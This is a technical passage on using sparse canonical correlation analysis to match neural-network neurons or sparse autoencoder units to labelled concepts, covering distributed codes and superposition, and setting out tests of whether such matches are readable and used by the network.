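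SuSiE builds the weights as a sum of effects, each belonging to exactly one variable, and estimates the probability that each variable is responsible for a given effect. For two near-duplicate neurons, these probabilities would each be close to one half, which describes the uncertainty better than listing only one of them. The study did not test CCA, but an analyst could use SuSiE for one concept at a time.

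*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) recommends reporting several equivalent models and naming the variables that can substitute for each other. If neurons 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, and so are neurons 3 and 4, four pairs are equally good, so reporting "either 1 or 2, with either 3 or 4" is more accurate than reporting any single pair.

Highly correlated neurons are interchangeable only for predicting the label on inputs like those in the sample. They may respond differently to other inputs, and later layers may give them different weights. Switching off one neuron could therefore change the network's output much more than switching off another, even if the two correlate at 0.999 on the labelled data.

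## Concepts spread over many neurons

A short list drawn from near-duplicate neurons may be unstable, but it is still accurate. Short lists do worse in a distributed code, where many neurons each carry part of a concept.

In superposition, a related but different idea, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if A changes their values by (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer can read A from neuron 1, whose value is 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. Weighted sums of the two neurons work the same way for B and C, so the next layer can read any of the three features without error as long as only one is present. If A and B occur together, both readings fall to 0.5, so superposition is better suited to rare features,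 which seldom occur together.

CCA's variates are plain weighted sums, with no ReLU to remove this interference. For any set of uncorrelated labels, the R² values from predicting each label with the same p neurons add up to at most p. If A, B and C are uncorrelated and equally common, each has an R² of 2/3, or a correlation of 0.82. If 16 neurons stored 64 such features equally well, no weighted sum would correlate with any of them above 0.5, with or without an l1 penalty.

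### A hundred weak neurons

Suppose 100 neurons each carry 0.2y plus noise, where y is a concept with unit variance and each neuron's noise is independent and also has unit variance. All the neurons are equally good, so the best readout of any k of them gives them equal weights. Its correlation with the concept is

√(0.04k / (1 + 0.04k)).

| Neurons used | Correlation with the concept |
|---|---|
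| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.89 |

Accuracy falls gradually as the list gets shorter, and no length is clearly the right one. A single neuron carrying y plus half a unit of noise would also reach 0.89 by itself. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by plotting the held-out correlation against the number of neurons. The curve is flat from the start for the single neuron and climbs slowly for the weak neurons.

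Sampling error alone determines which weak neurons are selected. Lists of ten neurons from two separate samples would share only one on average, although both lists would have a held-out correlation of about 0.53. Clustering helps with near-duplicates but not with these neurons, because they correlate with each other at only 0.04.

A strong penalty can also make the method miss the concept completely. With unlimited data, the lasso penalty of 0.2 used in earlier examples would set all 100 weights to zero, since each neuron's correlation with the concept is just under 0.2. An empty list of neurons is therefore not evidence that a layer lacks the concept. A dense fit would show that the information is there, but a dense fit needs more labelled inputs.

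### A neuron that cancels another

Suppose neuron 1 carries y + 2z and neuron 2 carries z, where y is the concept, z is unrelated to it, and both have unit variance. Neuron 1 alone has a correlation of 0.45 with y, but subtracting twice neuron 2 from it leaves exactly y. Yet neuron 2 has zero correlation with y, so any method that scores neurons one at a time will drop it.

Sparse CCA algorithms fail here if they treat neurons as uncorrelated. Witten's method gives neuron 2 a weight of zero even without a penalty, because its covariance with the concept is zero. So do TOSCCA, the method of Asteris and colleagues, and the elastic-net versions that threshold each variable separately. The group penalties that Lin and colleagues tested do not help either. Placing both neurons in one group lets neuron 2 be selected, but its weight within the group still depends on its own covariance with the concept.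 In a finite sample, neuron 2 will correlate slightly with y by chance, so these methods may select it, but the sign of its weight will be wrong about half the time.

Adding a label for z helps Witten's method only if the l1 bounds are loose. Without bounds, the second pair gives the two neurons weights of 0.71 and −0.71 (for columns scaled to unit variance), and the resulting variate has a correlation of 0.97 with y. If the bounds allow only one neuron and one concept per pair, the method returns neuron 2 with z, neuron 1 with z and neuron 1 with y, and never combines the two neurons.

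SAR, ECCAR, the Fantope methods and the method of Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor all use the covariances among neurons, so they can find the combination. With a single concept, ECCAR is a lasso, which gives these results for columns scaled to unit variance:

| Penalty | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Correlation with y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.76 | −1.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.29 | −1.05 | 0.99 |
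| 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |

Neuron 2 becomes useful only after neuron 1 has entered the model, because it can then remove the unwanted z. It gets a weight if its covariance with the residual exceeds the penalty, which happens only for penalties below about 0.21. Accuracy drops much more suddenly than with the weak neurons. A ridge penalty makes the problem worse by lowering this limit, from 0.21 to 0.14 when it adds 1 to each neuron's variance. Analysts using these methods should therefore check whether a much weaker penalty gives a much higher held-out correlation.

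### How many neurons real concepts need

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied this question with k-sparse probes, classifiers that use at most k neurons. They tested over 100 features, such as a text's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation, in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The neurons came from the models' MLP blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For each layer, they varied k from 256 down to 1 and tested the probes on held-out text.

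In early layers, many features were in superposition. Three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. An l1 penalty suits a concept like this because only a few neurons are involved, but someone who examined the three neurons individually could easily misinterpret them.

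Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. In the smallest model, fixing a French neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the error by only 0.2%. A plausible reason is that the larger model has many other neurons that help predict French text, so a neuron can identify a concept well and still contribute little to the model's predictions.

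Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but there were many exceptions. The number of neurons used for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size. A larger model may use more neurons for some features, because it can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in all caps, instead of a small model's single neuron for capital letters.

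For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best set of k neurons. But to save computation, they first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. This filter would remove neuron 2 in the cancelling example, because its average activation is the same in both cases. The chosen set is therefore guaranteed to be the best only among the neurons that pass the filter, and some features may need fewer neurons than the probes suggested.

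A probe measures how many neurons are enough to read a concept, but the model may use a different number. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses for subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The team estimated each neuron's effect on this preference from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activations.

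About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference on held-out sentences, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. (A neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two.) This is a tiny share of the model's neurons, but it is many for a distinction as simple as singular versus plural. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

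Some steps in a computation depend on far fewer neurons. In questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the activation of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples. But for the Dallas question alone, 257 neurons had large estimated effects, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

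The sets had to be about 100 times larger when the variables were the outputs of the MLP blocks, which mix the neurons before adding them to the residual stream. A concept can therefore look widely distributed because the analyst chose coordinates whose axes have no special role.

### One job per neuron, many neurons per concept

In 2023, many researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" and proposed SAE units instead. In several studies from late 2026, researchers disagreed.

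*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination. A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to be extensions of one original job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

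Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which studied what neurons add to a model's output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But they also found that facts are distributed, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

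These findings are consistent because "one main job" refers to the number of concepts per neuron, while a short list requires few neurons per concept. If 1,000 neurons each served exactly one of 20 concepts, each concept would still have 50 neurons on average. In the example with 100 weak neurons, every neuron carries the same single concept, yet the best list of ten reaches a correlation of only 0.53.

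Matching a broad label can take many neurons, even if each neuron responds perfectly to one specific thing. Cammarata found that image models with limited capacity have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars. Suppose cars appear in 10% of pictures, and 50 neurons each perfectly detect a different one of 50 equally common kinds. One neuron correlates with the car label at 0.13, ten together at 0.43, 25 at 0.69, and all 50 at 1. Replacing the car label with 50 specific labels would give 50 perfect one-to-one matches. The apparent spread of a concept therefore depends partly on how finely people label it.

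Gurnee and colleagues warn that probe accuracy cannot distinguish this situation from superposition, since in both a probe on one neuron does badly and a probe on several does well. Checking which neurons are active together can help. Only one car neuron responds to each car, whereas the three "social security" neurons all respond to the same phrase. It does not settle every case, because a model may also combine separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" to represent a living female soccer player.

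The evidence for clean neurons also applies only indirectly to CCA, which uses a neuron's activations rather than its output. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron with a single output, adding the name "John", that is active both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer John. Its activations would correlate imperfectly with either a "Bible" or a "computer security" label, so for CCA it still behaves like a neuron with two functions.

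Weak activations are also a problem, because CCA uses every activation, including the weak ones that are hardest to describe. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting, and on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are near the top or bottom 3% of their range. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. Setting weak activations to zero before running CCA might give cleaner matches, but it could also remove the many small signals that make up a distributed concept.

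Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its expert sub-networks. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the same rise in loss is allowed. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to an analyst who wants a list of five neurons. But neither figure gives the number of neurons per concept, since a model represents many concepts at each token.

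*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some direct evidence that selected neurons are less accurate than trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using a short list of neurons, because the classifiers also had labels to learn from.

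Together, the 2026 studies make it more likely that an analyst can understand the individual neurons on a list, but they give much less reason to expect the list to be short or complete.

### Replacing neurons with SAE units

If neurons mix several features, an analyst can replace the neuron activation matrix with a matrix of SAE activations, with one column per SAE unit, and run sparse CCA on that and the concept matrix. The penalty then selects units instead of neurons. An SAE applies a nonlinear function and usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, so it can separate features that no weighted sum of neurons could. In the example with features A, B and C, an SAE with three units could represent each feature exactly if only one is present at a time.

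*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) tests whether separating mixed features makes networks easier to match. In its theory, two networks store the same uncorrelated features in different mixtures. If one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best one-to-one match has a correlation of 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. An ideal method for separating the features would raise the correlation to 1.

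They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the random starting weights. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Matching SAE units instead of neurons greatly improved the correlation between networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because those two networks had stored few of the same features. In a separate check, the SAE units matched the known features better than the neurons did in every network. This is the closest of their experiments to matching units with concepts, because the known features serve as perfect labels.

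In full-size image models, SAE units improved one-to-one matching at both tested layers of a vision Transformer and at a deep layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, but made it worse at a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues did not test CCA, but when they used regression to predict one network's neurons, the other network's SAE units generally worked better than its neurons. Predicting SAE units from SAE units mostly worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, perhaps because errors from two SAEs add up. Matching with human labels needs an SAE on only one side, so it would avoid that problem.

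Tests with human labels are less encouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the SAE units, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained an l1-penalised logistic probe on them. They compared these SAE probes with other methods, including an ordinary logistic probe on all the model's original activations. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the SAE probes among the options and once without.

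With plenty of balanced data, validation chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no overall advantage with scarce data or unbalanced classes either, and they worked better with more units. The SAE may have discarded useful information, or the concepts may have been spread over many SAE units too. Selecting units by their individual differences would also miss any unit useful only for cancelling another. The comparison was with dense probes, and the activations came from the residual stream, so these results do not show that short lists of neurons would have done better.

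A single unit can match a label almost perfectly and still represent something narrower. One unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC was 0.64 on text translated into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this explained most of the probe's failure in French. A concept matrix built only from English text could not have revealed the problem, however many inputs it had.

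The SAE may also have no unit for the concept the analyst wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 units on CLIP's image encoder. They used an automatic tool to label each unit with the best-fitting concept from a list, then counted how many of the concepts had at least one unit.

| Concept list | Concepts | Share with a unit |
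|---|---|---|
| Broden (visual attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

Many common words have no clear visual meaning, so the lowest figure probably overstates the problem. Near-synonyms can also go unmatched because each unit gets only one concept. But 27–45% of the concepts in the two ImageNet-related lists had no unit, even though the SAE was trained on ImageNet images. Sparse CCA could still represent a missing concept by combining units, but this would lose the one-to-one match that made SAE units attractive.

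Kulkarni and colleagues also measured whether activating a unit pushed an image-describing model towards the unit's assigned concept. Only about 19% of units scored above average both on this measure and on how well the concept fitted the unit. The average is an arbitrary dividing line, but the result shows that a unit that matches a concept well does not necessarily control the output.

Some concepts do not fit single units well because their values form a curve or surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week formed a cycle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and colours formed a curved surface. Moving the activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes seem to matter to its computations.

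Such shapes make a penalty on the concept side risky, even without an SAE, because a concept that occupies only two dimensions of the layer can need nearly all the labels. Suppose a layer stores the seven days of the week, all equally common, as evenly spaced points on a circle, and the concept matrix has one column per day. Dense CCA can give all seven labels weights that follow a cosine or sine curve, which gives two pairs with a correlation of 1. If the penalty leaves only Wednesday, the highest possible correlation is 0.58, because the nearby points for Tuesday and Thursday also have high values in Wednesday's direction.

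An SAE could represent the circle with a small group of units that together span its plane, or with separate units for different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, splitting some parts of a shape very finely and covering others with several redundant units. Sparse CCA might then match Wednesday to a few overlapping units, some of which also respond to Tuesday. Retraining the SAE could divide the circle differently and change the list of matched units, even with the same network and labels. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of units instead, using statistics on which units tend to be active together or to exclude each other. An analyst could then use these groups in a group penalty.

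## Testing whether a sparse alignment can be read

People can call a match between neurons and concepts readable in at least four senses, and each needs its own test.

| Sense of "readable" | Test |
|---|---|
| The list is short | Count the non-zero weights on both sides |
| People can predict activations from it | Give people the concepts and have them predict the neuron variate on new inputs |
| It agrees with other evidence about the inputs | Compare the neuron variate with labels left out of the fit |
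| It predicts the network's behaviour | Alter the selected neurons and measure how the outputs change |

An l1 penalty directly helps readability only by shortening the list of neurons and concepts. Sparse CCA would return five neurons and two concepts even from tables of random numbers.

### Short lists that mislead

Labels that usually occur together make a sparse alignment harder to read. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 90 show both a beak and a wing, five show only a beak and five show only a wing. A neuron that fires for either part correlates with each label at 0.97. If the penalty allows only one label, sparse CCA keeps "beak" or "wing" depending on chance variation in the sample. If it keeps "beak", someone who predicts the neuron's activity from that label will be right on 995 of the 1,000 pictures. The five mistakes are the pictures with a wing but no beak, so a test needs many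 more such pictures than a random sample contains.

Weights with opposite signs turn a direction into a contrast, like the one between hardware and operating systems in the newsgroup posts. Suppose neuron 1 detects birds, neuron 2 detects dogs, and CCA pairs neuron 1 minus neuron 2 with bird minus dog. The neuron variate is 1 for a bird, −1 for a dog and 0 for a car. It is also 0 for a bird and a dog together, although a reader who sees only the names "bird" and "dog" might expect a high value. Reversing every sign on both sides leaves the correlation unchanged, so the choice of which end of the contrast is positive is arbitrary.

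Later pairs are harder to read because they describe only the correlation that earlier pairs left unexplained. Suppose 30% of pictures show animals and a third of those show dogs. Neuron 1 follows the animal label exactly, and neuron 2 follows the dog label with some noise. The first pair is neuron 1 with "animal". The second pair must be uncorrelated with the first, so CCA subtracts a third of the animal label from the dog label. The resulting concept variate is 0.67 for dogs, −0.33 for other animals and 0 for everything else. This looks like a contrast between dogs and other animals, but neuron 2 responds no differently to cats than to cars. Checking each selected neuron against the original labels would reveal the mismatch. Witten's method does not require uncorrelated variates, and with one neuron and one concept per pair it would match neuron 2 with "dog" unless the noise were very strong.

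If the table has no label for what a neuron responds to, the method uses the nearest substitute. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 50 tennis pictures among 1,000, but the table has no tennis label. The "sports ball" label applies to 100 pictures, including 40 of the tennis ones, so it correlates with the neuron at 0.54. A noisy ball detector could equally produce that value. The pictures where the label and the neuron disagree are more informative. The neuron fires on ten tennis pictures without the ball label and on none of the 60 labelled pictures of other ball games, which suggests that it responds to tennis rather than to balls in general.

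In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) use such disagreements systematically. They fit an l1-penalised regression from one image network's neurons to concepts that an algorithm extracted from another network, and display the images for which the prediction is much too high or much too low. They warn that the images with the highest values can be misleading, because squared error penalises mistakes on high values most. Two variates can therefore share their top images but be unrelated on the rest. Sparse CCA carries a similar risk, since a few extreme inputs can dominate a correlation.

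### Whether people can predict the activations

An analyst can test whether people can predict the neuron variate by giving them the concept names with their signs and asking which of two new inputs has the higher value. This can reveal whether people misread a contrast or understand a label differently from the annotators, which computing the answer from the concept variate would not.

Showing people only the inputs that activate a neuron most is too lenient a test of its label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the dogs and the cat activate it, and "animal" fits those three pictures as well as "pet" does.

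They checked 18 scores for this problem by randomly removing half of a concept's positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and by adding extra ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and two measures of overlap (F1 and intersection over union). The result for correlation is mildly encouraging for sparse CCA. The difference in mean activation failed, although the sparse-probing studies described earlier used it to preselect neurons or SAE units.

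Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct human evidence on whether single neurons are the right units to list. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, they compared neurons with learned directions, each of which can combine many neurons. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments and analysed the responses of those who passed their attention checks. Each person completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions.

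In each trial, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two further pictures also activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly just by noticing, for instance, that none of the strongly activating pictures contained monkeys. The other two experiments reduced this problem by using weakly activating pictures that showed similar kinds of object to the strongly activating ones.

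| Network | Contrast pictures | People analysed | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any objects | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar objects | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar objects | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues started with 80 neurons in each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn ten directions from its layer's activations. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest on those pictures. People did better with the learned directions than with the neurons in every experiment, and the advantage increased in deeper layers.

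The learned directions drew on many neurons. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each direction was with an index that is 0 for equal weights on all neurons and 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction with equal weights on about 195 of them would score 0.40. Shortening a list of neurons can therefore make it harder to recognise what they respond to. The study did not test CCA or give people any concept names. Its results still suggest that a trial of sparse CCA should have people judge the whole neuron variate as well as each selected neuron, because several neurons that make little sense individually may together represent something recognisable.

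The result may not hold for newer networks. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. For language models, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy, because a description that confused beaks with wings would do almost as well.

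The two-choice task also has a flaw, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated with an earlier version of the task. The study replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision Transformer, presumably by ruling out the picture that resembled the weakly activating ones. Scores from different models are therefore not directly comparable, and neurons and learned directions might also have different baselines.

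Their replacement tasks have people click where a feature is active in a new picture or describe it in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people on SAE units from six image models. People were most confident about units from DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But their clicks for those units scored only 71, the lowest of the six models, on a scale where chance is 50. The best model scored 86. Asking people whether a list of neurons makes sense is a poor substitute for asking them to predict something.

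### Other labels and edited pictures

Labels left out of the fit provide an easy check. If sparse CCA matches some neurons with "beak", their variate should also correlate with a held-out "feather" label, and it should not correlate with labels that have no plausible connection, as with blood type in the health models. But this check can mislead when the held-out label shares a confound with the fitted one. If most birds in the pictures appear against the sky, a sky detector will correlate with both "beak" and "feather".

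Klotz and colleagues addressed this by editing the pictures. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units and matched the units to 312 attributes in a collection of bird photographs (CUB) and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes (COCO). Their matching method treats each unit as either on or off:

1. Choose the unit that best matches the label, giving more credit for avoiding false alarms than for finding every case.
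2. Set aside the positive cases that this unit covers.
3. Choose the unit that best matches the remaining cases.
4. Stop when another unit no longer improves the overall match, or after three units.

The group counts as on if any of its units is on. With ten units per label, one SAE scored 0.34 above an untrained one on COCO when the researchers set aside the covered cases, but only 0.08 above it when they took the ten best individual matches. Part of this gap arises because each added unit contributes its own false alarms. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about selecting neurons individually, as Witten's method does once the concept variate is fixed.

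An image-editing model then changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain belly to a striped one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After automatic and manual checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. The test score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in the group matched to the added attribute and Δ_rem is the average change in the group matched to the removed one. If the first group switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, Δ_add is 0.5. If the second switches off in 40% and never switches on, Δ_rem is −0.4 and the score is 0.9. For scenes, where the edits only remove objects, Δ_add is 0.

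Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. Trained SAEs with a better statistical match did not reliably respond better to edits. For CLIP embeddings of the bird photographs, the two scores were positively correlated across SAEs. For the scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups of units and negative for single units. The largest SAEs often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits.

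Some failures resemble the invented examples above. The unit matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis in general, including a picture with no visible ball. Units matched to orange upperparts also responded to orange underparts. Purple underparts were so rare that they appeared in none of the four pictures that most activated the units matched to them. Groups matched to attributes that the edits should have left alone also changed, in about 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Imperfect edits may explain some of these changes, since a blind check suggested that roughly 10% of the bird pairs were faulty.

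This test doesn't require an SAE. For sparse CCA, an analyst could run both versions of a picture through the network and check whether the neuron variate moves in the direction that the concept weights imply. In the beak-and-wing example, removing the beak while leaving the wing would not change the neuron, which would show that the label is wrong. Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that used the strength of activations, and on the edited pictures it did worse than the on-or-off version for nearly every SAE. CCA uses the strength of activations too, so it would be worth trying with both raw and on-or-off activations. Neurons are usually less sparse than SAE units, so the result may well differ for them.

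Labels for image patches need particular care because a unit can be most active on a patch other than the one it depends on. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder unit that was most active on a patch of floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that it depended on spilled pills, and the unit fired only when a frowning face was also present. If each row of the activation matrix is one patch, sparse CCA could match such a unit with "floor". Han and colleagues judged that about 14% of the units they inspected in one late layer had this mismatch.

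### Whether the network uses the neurons

A neuron can follow a concept perfectly even if the network doesn't use it for that concept. If a neuron fires equally for every dog and for nothing else, but later layers give it a weight of zero, its correlation with the dog label is 1 and switching it off changes nothing. CCA cannot detect this because it does not use the outgoing weights or the network's outputs. In preliminary work on learned features, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. For units matched between separately trained SAEs, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends counting the pairs that pass a test on the model's output, as well as those that point in similar directions.

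An ablation test removes the information that selected neurons carry and measures the effect. For a list of five neurons matched with dogs, it could work as follows:

1. On held-out dog pictures, fix the five neurons at their average activations and measure the fall in the network's probability for "dog".
2. Do the same on pictures without dogs, and measure the fall in the probability of the correct class.
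3. Draw 999 random sets of five neurons from the same layer. Match each random neuron to a selected one for average activation, variance and how often it is active.
4. Count how many random sets have at least as large an effect on the dog pictures as the selected set.

Suppose fixing the selected neurons at their average lowers the dog probability by six percentage points, and 12 of the 999 random sets lower it by at least as much. The p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013. If the probability of the correct class falls by a similar amount on pictures of cars, the neurons matter to the network but not specifically for dogs. The random sets need to be matched for activity because many neurons are almost always at zero. Fixing those at their average changes very little, so any five active neurons would look important by comparison.

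Redundancy can hide a real effect. Suppose three neurons each have activation 1 when a dog is present, and the next layer adds them up but caps the total at 1. Switching off one or two of them leaves the total at 1, and switching off all three reduces it to 0. If sparse CCA lists only two, switching those off will show no effect even though the network uses both. This matters in practice because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

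An analyst can check for redundancy by switching off each selected neuron together with its near-duplicates, then increasingly large groups of neurons that correlate with the concept. It also helps to reverse the test by keeping only the selected neurons and holding the layer's other neurons at their average values, much as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. In the three-neuron example, keeping any one of the neurons would preserve the whole signal.

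A replacement test can show whether the labels cover what the network uses. Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's values in a network with those predicted from another network, rebuilt the activations and measured how the output changed. For sparse CCA, an analyst could replace each selected neuron's activation with a prediction from its matched labels. Suppose a neuron fires for dogs and trucks, but its matched labels cover only dogs. The replacement removes the neuron's response to trucks, so if the network's output on truck pictures changes, the network also uses that unlabelled response.

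### A fair comparison

Sparse CCA needs to be compared with simpler methods that use the same number of neurons per match, because using more neurons will usually improve the fit. The following design uses five neurons per match, from a layer where the neuron basis matters, such as a ReLU layer. An analyst could repeat it with one neuron and with 20.

| Method | How to get five neurons |
|---|---|
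| Sparse CCA | Adjust the penalty until five remain |
| Dense CCA | Keep the five largest weights, with all columns scaled to unit variance |
| One-neuron matching | Rank neurons by their individual correlation with the target and keep the top five |
| Separate lasso probes | Adjust each probe's penalty until five remain |

The trial should include two versions of sparse CCA, Witten's method and ECCAR.

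1. Divide the pictures into sets for fitting, tuning and testing. With the 80 COCO labels, use 60 for fitting and hide 20, including some that often occur with the visible ones.
2. Run the comparison once with one concept per match and once with two. In the second case, give the lasso probes and one-neuron matching the sum and the difference of every pair of labels as possible targets. For 60 labels, that makes 3,540 targets. Without this step, sparse CCA could win merely because it was allowed to combine labels.
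3. Have each method return its 20 best matches, and count near-copies only once. Refit the weights on the selected neurons and concepts without a penalty, so that differences in shrinkage do not affect the result.
4. Measure the held-out correlation, the agreement with hidden labels and the overlap between lists from different subsamples. Repeat the whole selection on shuffled labels for a permutation test, and on an untrained copy of the network.
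5. Test every match on edited pictures and with the ablation test.
6. Have people predict which of two new pictures has the higher neuron variate, including many pictures in which labels that usually occur together appear apart. Give one group descriptions that belong to other matches, to measure how well people do without useful information.

For a similar two-choice task, Colin and colleagues planned for at least 60 people per condition. With five methods and one control group, that would require 360 people and, at 40 trials each, 14,400 responses. In pilot work for the 2026 study, they found that testing more features improved their estimates more than repeating trials on the same ones. Adding layers and networks would therefore be better than showing the same 20 matches more often.

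The trial also needs a ceiling to compare against. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares SAEs with feature dictionaries computed using knowledge of the relevant concepts. Here, a dense probe for each concept could serve the same purpose by showing how much information about the concept the layer contains and how much of it is lost by using only five neurons.

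The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. They could reasonably require sparse CCA to do better than the lasso probes both on edited pictures and in people's predictions, since probes are simpler to fit and explain. We have little reason to expect this when each match involves one concept. Sparse CCA is most likely to do better with larger combinations, where trying every target takes a lot of computation. For example, 60 labels have 34,220 possible sets of three, even before considering signs. But people would then have to understand contrasts among three or more concepts, so the prediction test would matter even more.
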